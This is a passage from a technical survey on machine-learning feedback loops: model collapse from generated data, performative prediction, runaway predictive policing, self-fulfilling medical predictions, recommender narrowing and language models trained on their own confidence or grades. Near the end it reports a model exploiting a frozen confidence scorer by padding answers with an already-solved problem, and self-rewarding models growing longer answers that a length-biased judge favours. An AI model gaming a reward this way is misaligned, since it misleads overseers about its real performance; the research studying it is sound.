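Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on the definition. If collapse means that the error grows without limit, accumulation prevents it. But adding generated data never reduces the error below its starting level, whereas adding the same amount of real data would reduce it toward zero. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, under which a model also collapses if it stops improving as its training set grows. They show that even a small constant share of generated data can cause this. Their main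 setting assumes that the generated data come from a fixed, flawed source, which is harsher than assuming a source that improves as developers retrain it.

Keeping all the data also makes training more expensive with every generation, because the pool keeps growing. Shi and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which developers keep all the data but train on a random subset of fixed size. If each generation adds as much synthetic data as there was real data at the start, real data makes up only a tenth of both the pool and the subset after nine additions. The bound above doesn't cover this case, because each training run includes fewer real examples than the last. Shi and colleagues report that their models also drifted toward copying when data accumulated. Accumulation limits the damage when developers train on the whole pool, but may only delay it when the training budget is fixed.

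### Adding new human data each round

People keep writing new text, so real training sets usually gain some human data in every round. Hardt calculates how much this helps, treating the problem as a special case of a more general theory of retraining for predictors that influence their own data. Let P* be the true probabilities of the next word in a given context and Pₜ the model's probabilities after t rounds. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the current model and the rest is new human text, a model that fits this mixture exactly satisfies

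Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ · (Pₜ − P*).

Suppose the correct probability of a word is 20 percent and the model gives it 30 percent. If the model generates 90 percent of the next training set (λ = 0.9), the word appears there 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 percent of the time, so the error drops from 10 points to 9. After t rounds, λᵗ of the initial error remains. After 20 rounds, about 12 percent of it is left, and the model gives the word a probability of 21.2 percent.

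The error can still shrink to zero when the human share does, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. With human shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half of the original.

These population results assume unlimited data, so they leave out sampling noise. When λ = 1, meaning there is no human data, the formula predicts that the model never changes, but in the Gaussian calculation, which includes sampling noise, the model loses nearly all of its variety. Hardt's result therefore describes how quickly an old error fades but doesn't rule out new errors from sampling.

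Keeping all past data makes the initial error fade much more slowly. If every round adds the same amounts of human and generated text to a permanent pool, the error shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, t, and the size of the exponent is the human share of the additions. With a 10 percent share, the error falls roughly as t⁻⁰·¹. At that share, if the first pool is as large as one round's additions, 77 percent of the initial error remains after 20 rounds, and reaching 12 percent would take about two billion rounds. A large pool reduces the effect of noise in each new batch, but it also retains the mistakes in earlier batches, much as old labels did in the mail filter.

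Turgeman and Tirer add sampling noise to the accumulating case. Their model is a Gaussian fitted to a growing pool. Each new batch mixes real values with values from the current model, and the fitting procedure can't tell them apart. They prove that the fit converges to the true curve if and only if

Σ (1 − αₜ) · bₜ / Nₜ₊₁ = ∞,

where αₜ is the generated share of batch t, bₜ is the size of the batch and Nₜ₊₁ is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the new real data's share of the whole pool. Hardt arrives at the same condition without noise, so in this model sampling noise doesn't change which loops recover.

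When batches stay the same size, any fixed share of real data above zero is enough for the error to fall toward zero. If the share shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the round number, it shrinks too fast and the error settles at a positive level. A share of about 1/ln t shrinks slowly enough for the error to keep falling. At round 10,000, the first rule gives 1 percent real data per batch and the second about 11 percent. Turgeman and Tirer simulated both rules for 100,000 rounds, averaging over 20,000 runs. The error leveled off under the first rule and kept falling under the second.

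Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. When less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, just as it would with purely real data. When the generated fraction α is more than half, the squared error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to N to the power −2(1 − α). At 90 percent generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data.

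The table compares three shares of generated data. The middle two columns follow from Hardt's formulas, and the last follows from Turgeman and Tirer's. The third column again assumes that the first pool is the same size as the data added in one round.

| Generated share of new data | Initial error left after 20 rounds, training on new data only | Initial error left after 20 rounds, all data kept | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error, all data kept |
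|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | under 0.001 percent | 24 percent | slightly more than 2 times |
| 90 percent | 12 percent | 77 percent | 32 times |
| 99 percent | 82 percent | 97 percent | about 10¹⁵ times |

Not knowing which data are real can make estimates much less accurate. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, a pool of one million values, 90 percent of them generated, contains about 100,000 real ones, yet the mean fitted to the pool is only about as accurate as one fitted to 100 real values. Perfect detection of generated data would restore the lost accuracy, but reliable detection is still an open problem.

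Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on a mix of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. FID stayed better than at the start when any constant share of the new images was real. Without new real images, it never improved but remained bounded. Both results agree with the theory. But when most new images were generated, FID stopped improving at some point, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect their simple training procedure was the cause.

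### Errors that return in every round

One would expect such a plateau if each round of training adds a new error. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies this case for models that train on a mixture of new real data and the latest model's output. If a fraction r of the data is real, an error made m rounds ago has a weight of about (1 − r)²ᵐ, on a scale that behaves like a squared error. An error from ten rounds ago therefore has a weight of 12 percent with 10 percent real data, and about one in a million with 50 percent.

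But each round adds new error, so the total doesn't go to zero. If every round adds the same amount, the weights sum to 1/(1 − (1 − r)²), which makes the total about 5.3 times one round's error with 10 percent real data and 1.3 times with 50 percent. These totals are rough because the researchers derive the weights only for small errors and up to constant factors.

Another experiment ran for 20 generations on artificial data with several clusters in ten dimensions. The clusters stayed intact with 90 percent real data, spread visibly with 50 percent, and dispersed more and more with 10 percent. Because the samples became more scattered, a developer who looks only for shrinking variety could miss this kind of decline.

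Errors can build up over repeated retraining even when each model learns its training data perfectly. A diffusion model normally stops removing noise slightly early, because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a little noise stays in the image. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) assumes that the model learns perfectly and makes no other mistake. The leftover noise still enters the next training set, and the next model learns it and adds its own.

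This retraining loop provably converges to a fixed point, a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real data. If a fraction r of the training data is real in each round, the copy blurred k times has a weight of r(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹. The average number of blurrings is therefore 1/r, which is two with 50 percent real data and ten with 10 percent. The fixed point is stable but doesn't match the real data, and the largest errors are in fine structure. For instance, two nearby peaks in the data merge into one in copies that have been blurred enough times.

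Hardt's formula assumes that each model reproduces its training data exactly, so it predicts that any constant share of human data leads back to the truth. With early stopping, the same share leads to the blurred mixture instead. Khelifa and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, developers can remove the accumulated blur by stopping later with each generation, so that the leftover noise shrinks toward zero.

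## What happens when predictions change the data they are later trained on?

A video site's watch-time predictor and a bank's credit model can retrain on real outcomes without any generated data, but their earlier predictions helped produce those outcomes. Performative feedback is the effect of a deployed model's predictions on the outcomes it later trains on.

Fybish and Susnjak list two forms of this feedback separately. A prediction can change the outcome itself, as with the bank's higher interest rate. It can also determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves never learns whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

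### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback as a map from models to data. If a developer deploys a model with weights θ, the world produces data with the distribution D(θ). The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), the data that its own deployment brings about. They then define two kinds of model:

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model's deployment produces. Retraining returns the same model, so it is a fixed point.
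- A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk, with each candidate judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows how stable and optimal forecasts differ. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and publishing a forecast above 50 percent raises that chance by a fifth of the excess. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because it makes the chance 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75 percent. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average squared error, is 83.3 percent, although the event then happens only 76.7 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict, so the error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. This forecast is optimal only for the forecaster's error, and the people affected may be no better off.

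Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε · L/γ < 1.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the weights. L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its lowest point. If two copies of a system start with different weights, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between their weights by at most εL/γ. For squared error on a single number, L equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1. In the watch-time example in which half of the prediction came back as extra viewing, ε was 0.5.

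Under similar conditions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so they stay close when feedback is weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that they can be far apart when feedback is stronger, and identifies conditions under which a developer can minimize the performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

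Retraining may also never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. No prediction is stable under this rule, and if a developer retrains on only the latest outcome, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In practice, cutoffs can cause abrupt changes like this. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a student gets help.

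### Strong feedback and a penalty on large predictions

Hardt studies what happens when the model's influence is large. He assumes that the average outcome for an item is α times a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, plus β times the current prediction. The training procedure minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which discourages large predictions. If the model can fit every item exactly, retraining gives

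next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so the process converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. The fixed point is α × stable signal / (1 + δ − β).

The table starts from a prediction of 14 minutes for a video whose own merits account for 5 minutes (α × stable signal = 5), with β = 1.5.

| Penalty δ | Factor per round | First predictions, in minutes | Final prediction | Actual watch time at that point |
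|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 14, 26, 44, 71 | none, grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1 | 0.75 | 14, 13, 12.3, 11.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 14, 6.5, 3.7, 2.6 | 2 | 8 |

The penalty stops the growth but makes the predictions too low. With δ = 1, the model predicts 10 minutes forever while visitors watch for 20. The operator's choice of δ also affects how long people watch, since lower predictions lead to less prominent placement.

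Retraining preserves the order of the videos if β is the same for all of them. With δ = 1, a second video that earns 3 minutes on its merits settles at a prediction of 6, so the better video still ranks first. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of items by their stable signal but not the absolute values. In his example, a click depends 90 percent on the site's ranking and 10 percent on the quality of the item, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. This can take many rounds. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, 12 percent of the initial error remains after 20 rounds, the same as for a language model trained on 90 percent generated text.

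A site that needs only a ranking can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this leads to the ranking by stable signal for any positive β, from almost any starting point. His basic proof again assumes that β is the same for every item.

### Equal quality, unequal predictions

That assumption is doubtful for a video site. People may search for one video by name, while another gets most of its viewers from the recommended slots, so the second depends more on the site's prediction. Hardt's formula also covers this case, with a separate β for each item. Suppose two videos each earn 0.5 hours of viewing on their merits, with β = 0.2 for the first and β = 0.6 for the second. Without a penalty, they settle at

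0.5 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.625 hours and 0.5 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.25 hours.

Both values are stable, and both predictions are correct, because visitors do watch the second video for twice as long. Further retraining will never reveal that the videos are equally good. The predictions are accurate for viewing under the site's current layout, but if the site treats them as a measure of quality, it has a stable error.

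The ranking can also be wrong. If the first video improves so that it would get 0.6 hours on its merits, its prediction rises only to 0.75 hours, far below the weaker video's. A penalty reduces the distortion by shrinking the feedback that has built up over many rounds. In this example, the better video ranks first once δ exceeds 1.6, but the model then predicts less than 40 percent of the actual viewing time. An operator who doesn't know each item's β can't tell how large a penalty the ranking needs, although successive models contain some information about β.

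### Mixtures of models

A penalty changes the objective, and Hardt's results depend on assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions. Two 2026 papers removed the need for those assumptions by no longer requiring a single final model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the operator keep every deployed model and pick one at random for each use. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture on the data the mixture produced.

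Many ordinary learning procedures provably yield a stable mixture, however strongly or abruptly people respond to the predictions. The procedure only needs to have "no regret", which means that any excess in its average loss over that of the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with no false minima). Retraining on all past data has it too if the curvature of the loss also stays above some positive amount.

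In the example with outcomes of 0 and 1, a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. If the developer retrains on all outcomes so far, starting from a prediction of 0, the next predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, which approach one half. The outcomes keep switching, so a prediction near one half is always wrong by about one half. This prediction is stable because no other fixed prediction would have done better on that record. It is also optimal in this case, but Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can have the highest possible performative risk.

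A stable mixture can also require many deployments, and each one takes time and organizational effort. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d · log(1/e), where d is the number of weights and e is the departure from perfect stability that the operator will accept. Halving e adds roughly d deployments, whereas with the earlier method it multiplies the number needed. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case when e is very small. They estimate that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, so the new method could suit a credit score with ten weights but not a network with millions. The new method also produces a mixture that is stable in a slightly stricter sense. When feedback is weak enough to meet the original convergence condition,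 the operator can average the weights of the models in such a mixture and use the resulting single model.

### Patrols that find crime only where they go

Predictive policing is an example of the other form of feedback, in which predictions determine what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a precinct with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, colored by district. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn, while crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

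When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives still settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the initial record is large, the final split stays close to the initial one, so a district that begins with 90 percent of the records keeps about 90 percent of the patrols.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 percent of them to B. But the odds that the next record comes from B are always 1.1 times the odds of drawing a B ball. B's share of new records is therefore always higher than its share of old ones, and the only stable state is for B to get every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn converges to this state with probability 1.

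However, B's share may approach its limit very slowly. If we ignore chance and start each district with ten records, B's share reaches 60 percent after about 1,400 new records and 90 percent after about 350 billion. With rates this close, the initial records and early luck matter far more in practice than the runaway effect.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents in a historical data set, using estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. They removed each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 percent per round, to imitate a predictor trained on recent data. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share moved toward 100 percent. Removing balls contributes to this by keeping the total small enough for new balls to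 matter, though the researchers report similar results without removal.

Crime reports from residents reduce the problem because they enter the record no matter where police patrol. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, the urn model's formula gives the busier area 59.9 percent of patrols instead of 56.7. That error is small, but the result assumes that residents in both areas report crime equally well. Ensign and colleagues doubt that reporting is independent of where police patrol.

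Reweighting can remove the remaining error. Suppose both districts have a 10 percent crime rate and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the precinct keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, it keeps 10 percent of A's records and 90 percent of B's. That leaves about nine from each, which matches the equal crime rates. Weighting each record by one divided by its district's patrol share has the same effect.

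The researchers tested this filter on PredPol, a commercial system then used in Los Angeles and other cities. In 300 simulated year-long runs, PredPol's unfiltered predictions varied widely and did not converge to the correct shares. With the filter, they fluctuated around the correct shares but remained noisy. The filter works only if police sometimes visit every district and find crime there at the true rate. If officers overlook some offenses in one district, the filter preserves that bias. The evidence for both the runaway feedback and the fix comes from mathematics and simulation, not from measurements of real patrols.

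### Why one loop recovers and the other runs away

Hardt's model can recover a weak signal despite strong feedback, whereas the urn model exaggerates a difference of one percentage point until one district has everything. Recovery depends on every item continuing to appear in the data, however rarely, and on the model learning the average outcome per appearance. If a site shows a video a tenth as often, it collects a tenth as much data on it, but this doesn't by itself change the average viewing time per showing.

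The urn records only counts, so a day without a patrol looks the same as a day without crime. If the precinct divided crimes by patrols, it would get 10 and 11 percent and could set the correct split. Reweighting works because it does this division indirectly.

Hardt also assumes unlimited data, so rarely shown items cause no trouble in his theory. A real site may drop a video after 20 unlucky showings and never collect the data that would correct the prediction. The loop then behaves more like the urn, even if the model learns averages.

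### A medical model that looks better as patients do worse

In medicine, a prediction can decide who gets treatment, and the outcome then seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease. To reduce overtreatment, the center introduces a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. It then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

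Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 patients of each type. When everyone gets treatment, 60 of those with slow tumors and 40 of those with fast tumors survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive, so 20 more patients die. Yet the model's AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half.

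Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the center had previously treated no one, and then treated only patients with a good prognosis, the same rise would mean that the treated patients were living longer. An operator therefore can't judge from the AUC alone whether a model helps.

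Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal a change at first. The original model predicts 40 percent survival for fast tumors, but only 20 percent of these patients now survive. If the center responds by retraining, the new model predicts 20 percent, which is correct for patients who don't get radiotherapy. The new model recommends the same policy, and its calibration no longer reveals the drop in survival. The researchers show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so good calibration doesn't prove benefit either.

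A useful model can look less accurate over time. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital predicts which patients will soon return and gives those at high risk extra follow-up care. If the care works, fewer of them return and the predictions seem wrong. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes without recording who got the care, it may conclude that the patients were never at risk and stop giving them the extra care.

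*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, much like the reweighting of patrol records. This can work only if some comparable patients still receive treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates a harder case, in which a model rules out a form of artificial lung support for patients whose predicted survival is below 10 percent. If the technology improves, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it, and reweighting can't supply the missing outcomes. These medical examples are illustrations and don't establish how often deployed models cause such harm.

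### Recommender systems in simulation and in the field

Recommender systems retrain on choices that their own suggestions influenced, but most of the clear results about this feedback come from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates users who follow recommendations to varying degrees while the system keeps retraining on their choices. At any fixed degree of reliance, the variety of items each user consumed fell over time for every recommender and data set tested.

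At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations sometimes consumed a wider variety of products than those who relied less, even though variety had fallen in both groups since the start. Comparing heavy and light users on a single date could therefore suggest that recommendations broaden people's tastes, and hide the decline. The variety consumed by all users together often fell as reliance increased, but this depended on the recommender and the type of product.

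Field evidence is less consistent. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reviews online experiments and reports that their findings on variety often conflict. Some of the studies it cites found that recommendations steer people toward more similar items, or that the variety of music people listen to declines over time. The review also notes that simulated results depend heavily on modeling choices, such as how rational users are assumed to be.

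Even a randomized experiment may not measure the feedback loop. If a site turns recommendations off for a random half of its users, it learns how recommendations affect choices, but both halves may still share one model trained on everyone's data. To measure the effect of retraining, the site would need separate models for separate groups, one retrained on its own group's choices and another left frozen. Existing evidence makes narrowing plausible but doesn't show how large it is on a real platform.

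### Real labels that the model helped to make

When Tent wrongly labels a dog as a cat, a person can look at the image later and find the error, because the animal is still a dog. In performative feedback, the prediction changes the outcome that is recorded as the label. The borrower did default and the patient did die, so comparing predictions with recorded outcomes may show no error even when a different prediction would have led to a better outcome.

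Training on real outcomes also has an advantage. Watch time depends partly on the video itself, and in Hardt's model that is enough to stop an early error from lasting, whereas an update that only lowers entropy uses no information about which class is correct. (Chatbots tuned on user ratings are an intermediate case, because the ratings are real but the chatbot's style can influence them.) It is hard to separate the video's effect on watch time from the effect of the site's predictions. For the two equally good videos, the site could show both in the same position to randomly chosen visitors, regardless of its predictions. Both would then get 0.5 hours, which would show that the difference between 0.625 and 1.25 came entirely from the feedback.

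## What happens when a language model trains on its own confidence or grades?

Tent lowers the entropy of a classifier's predictions, and this objective doesn't require image inputs. Researchers have applied it to models that find answers in a text and, since 2025, to language models that write out solutions to math problems. Other language models learn from grades they give their own answers. These experiments are the most direct test of whether the classifier results carry over to language models.

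### Tent and CoTTA on streams of text

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied several image-classifier methods to question answering in *CTTA-T*. They used XLM-RoBERTa, which marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Choosing where an answer starts and ends is a classification task, so Tent applies almost unchanged. The data streams joined 7 or 11 tasks, including questions with typing or speech-recognition errors and questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

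Across six streams, the unadapted model marked exactly the right words for an average of 54.2 percent of questions. The average was 52.1 percent with SAR, 39.1 percent with CoTTA and 26.8 percent with Tent.

Tent's score depended heavily on the order of the tasks. On the same 11 tasks in three orders, it scored 36.0, 19.7 and 8.3 percent. With a sturdier version of the model, it scored 39.1, 23.1 and 55.9 percent, so the third order went from worst to best.

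According to Liu and colleagues, Tent's outputs became biased toward particular classes, which is called prediction collapse. Better tuning might have reduced the damage, because they used the same learning rate for every method and otherwise kept the default settings from earlier papers. The damage was much smaller when a different model classified a stream of reviews as positive or negative. The older methods they tested there, which did not include Tent, ended about 2 to 4 points below the unadapted model's 70.9 percent.

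CTTA-T proposes a method of the same name that uses an averaged teacher and, like CoTTA, resets randomly chosen weights. The method scored 55.9 percent on question answering, slightly above the unadapted model. Without the resets, the score fell to 47.6 percent, so the method's advantage over no adaptation depended on them.

### Turning confidence into a reward

A language model that writes text performs a classification at every token. It gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one and adds it to the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compare three ways to turn these probabilities into a reward for an answer of n tokens:

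- **Token-level entropy** averages the entropy Hₜ of each choice and reverses the sign, so confident choices earn more: r = −(1/n) Σ Hₜ.
- **Trajectory-level entropy** uses the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for length: r = (1/n) log p(answer).
- **Self-certainty** measures how far each choice is from a uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability: r = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

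Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same predictions differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model might assign probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, or of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropies are 0.85 and 1.14 bits, so a reward for low entropy is higher for the first set. Self-certainty is 1.30 for the first set and 1.84 for the second, so a reward for self-certainty is higher for the second, even though its top two tokens are equally likely. This happens because self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are.

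Most of these experiments use GRPO, a training method in which the model generates a group of seven or eight answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely.

Suppose four answers have self-certainty scores of 20, 21, 22 and 25. GRPO turns these into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Even if all four answers are wrong, GRPO makes the most confident one more likely. With a reward for correct answers, all four would score 0, which equals their average, so the model would learn nothing from the problem. To limit this drift, training usually includes a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

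Zhang and colleagues prove that all three rewards reduce entropy in a simplified model. A language model can raise its average confidence without becoming more confident in its answer, by writing text that is easy to continue, such as repetition. This is possible because it writes most of the text that its next choice depends on. An image classifier can't do the same because it doesn't choose its images.

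### Large gains within ten steps

The first results were strong. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes training on a single unlabeled problem. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that 10 steps of this training produced larger gains than reinforcement learning with thousands of examples and carefully designed rewards. It also describes a variant by Agarwal and colleagues that changes no weights and so has no feedback from one question to the next. The variant still brought a gain, and with it a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

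Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH data set. Each training step used 128 problems, with seven answers to each. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500, which contains 500 competition problems.

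| Reward | Steps | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 67.3 | 54.4 |
| Self-certainty | 10 | 81.1 | 61.8 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| Self-certainty | End of training | 79.2 | 61.2 |
| Correct answers | End of training | 82.6 | 63.6 |

After 10 training steps, the model trained on self-certainty scored higher than the one trained on correct answers. By the end of training it scored lower than that model, and its own scores had fallen slightly. It did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where its accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent even though all the training problems were math. The model trained on correct answers scored 8.5 percent on that test.

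Some of the improvement came from models learning to respond in the expected form. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially scored 0.2 percent on GSM8K because it wrote repetitive nonsense in reply to chat-style prompts, and self-certainty training raised its score to 71.1 percent. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on five benchmarks. The gains were very large for math-specialized Qwen models that started near zero because they often failed to follow instructions.

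### Decline after about twenty steps

Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same setup, with the same 7,500 problems and 128 per step. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Only Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extensive extra training on mathematics, was still improving at the end of its run.

They also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH500 by whether the result was right and whether it was in the required format.

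| Step | Right, in the required format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, correctly formatted right answers rose by 28, but the total number of right answers fell by two. The model had learned to present results it could already produce. By step 40 it had lost 28 more right answers, and the count in the required format was almost back where it began. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped.)

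Meanwhile, the model used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further point in an argument. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 training steps. The model tends to be uncertain at such words, so a reward for confidence discourages them. Zhang and colleagues argue that losing these words first reduces needless hesitation and then makes the model settle too early on a wrong answer. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but they did not test it by restoring the words.

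Researchers tested whether a model needs high initial entropy to benefit from this training. They averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. Those with an initial entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.436 or less hardly improved. However, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports strong gains for instruction-tuned models, so the threshold may not hold for other models or training procedures.

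### Longer runs

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models for 496 steps and found that training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed on math problems after about 200 steps, when it had trained on roughly 102,000 of its own answers. Zhang and colleagues report word counts only up to step 80, or about 82,000 answers, so their run with Qwen2.5-Math may have ended too early to show the same failure. Rahman and colleagues also used a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model (0.001 instead of 0.005), which could have hastened the collapse.

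Wrong labels alone don't explain it. In another experiment, they gave the model an answer key and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on math and science when 70 percent of the key was wrong. But that key stayed the same throughout training, and 30 percent of it was right. A self-certainty reward uses no ground truth, and every update changes the scorer as well as the answers.

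Models from Meta's Llama family were less tolerant of wrong labels, and their performance fell once half the labels were wrong. When trained on eight problems with correct answers, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1 percent of its highest reward after 55 training steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But it improved less on new problems, even though its answers were more varied than Qwen's. The clearer difference was in the written reasoning, which more often failed to support Llama's final answer, even when that answer was right.

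Rahman and colleagues partly repaired this before reinforcement learning began. They trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then learn from eight problems, from an answer key that was 70 percent wrong, and from majority votes. They did not test self-certainty as a reward on the repaired model. The result for Qwen2.5-Math suggests that better preparation might delay a collapse under that reward without preventing it.

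### What the collapsed models write

Collapsed language models fail in different ways. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, answers suddenly became much shorter while the updates became extremely large.

Zhao and colleagues trained a model using a frozen copy of the original to score its confidence. Around the 100th update, the model began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The added text was easy for the frozen copy to predict, which raised the average score for the whole response. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

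Frozen weights help image classifiers when they limit how much training can change the model. Here they supplied only the score, so training could still push the model toward text that exploited it. Zhao and colleagues did not see this exploitation when they scored with the current model, and they concluded that an updating scorer prevents it. Rahman and colleagues also computed self-certainty with the model being trained, but their models still collapsed, so an updating scorer is not enough to prevent collapse over longer runs.

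How confidence enters the update also matters. Zhao and colleagues report that, in their setup, training collapsed with a token-entropy reward but remained stable with a self-certainty reward. Training also collapsed when they minimized a loss based directly on self-certainty instead of comparing answers within a group.

### Models that grade their own answers

A request for a letter or advice has no single correct answer, so developers often ask a language model to grade the responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own grades. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades each on a five-point scale, and trains to prefer the highest-graded answer over the lowest. The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round, so each round of training changes the grader as well as the writer.

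"Self-Rewarding Language Models" reports three rounds of training with Meta's Llama 2 70B. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from about 10 percent after the first round to about 20 percent after the third. The answers also more than doubled in length. GPT-4's judgments tend to favor longer answers, so the win rate doesn't show how much of the gain came from better quality. Later versions of AlpacaEval correct for length.

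In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured judges' bias toward longer answers by padding answers with reworded copies of their own list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9 percent. Stronger judges may therefore resist crude padding, though length could still affect them in subtler ways.

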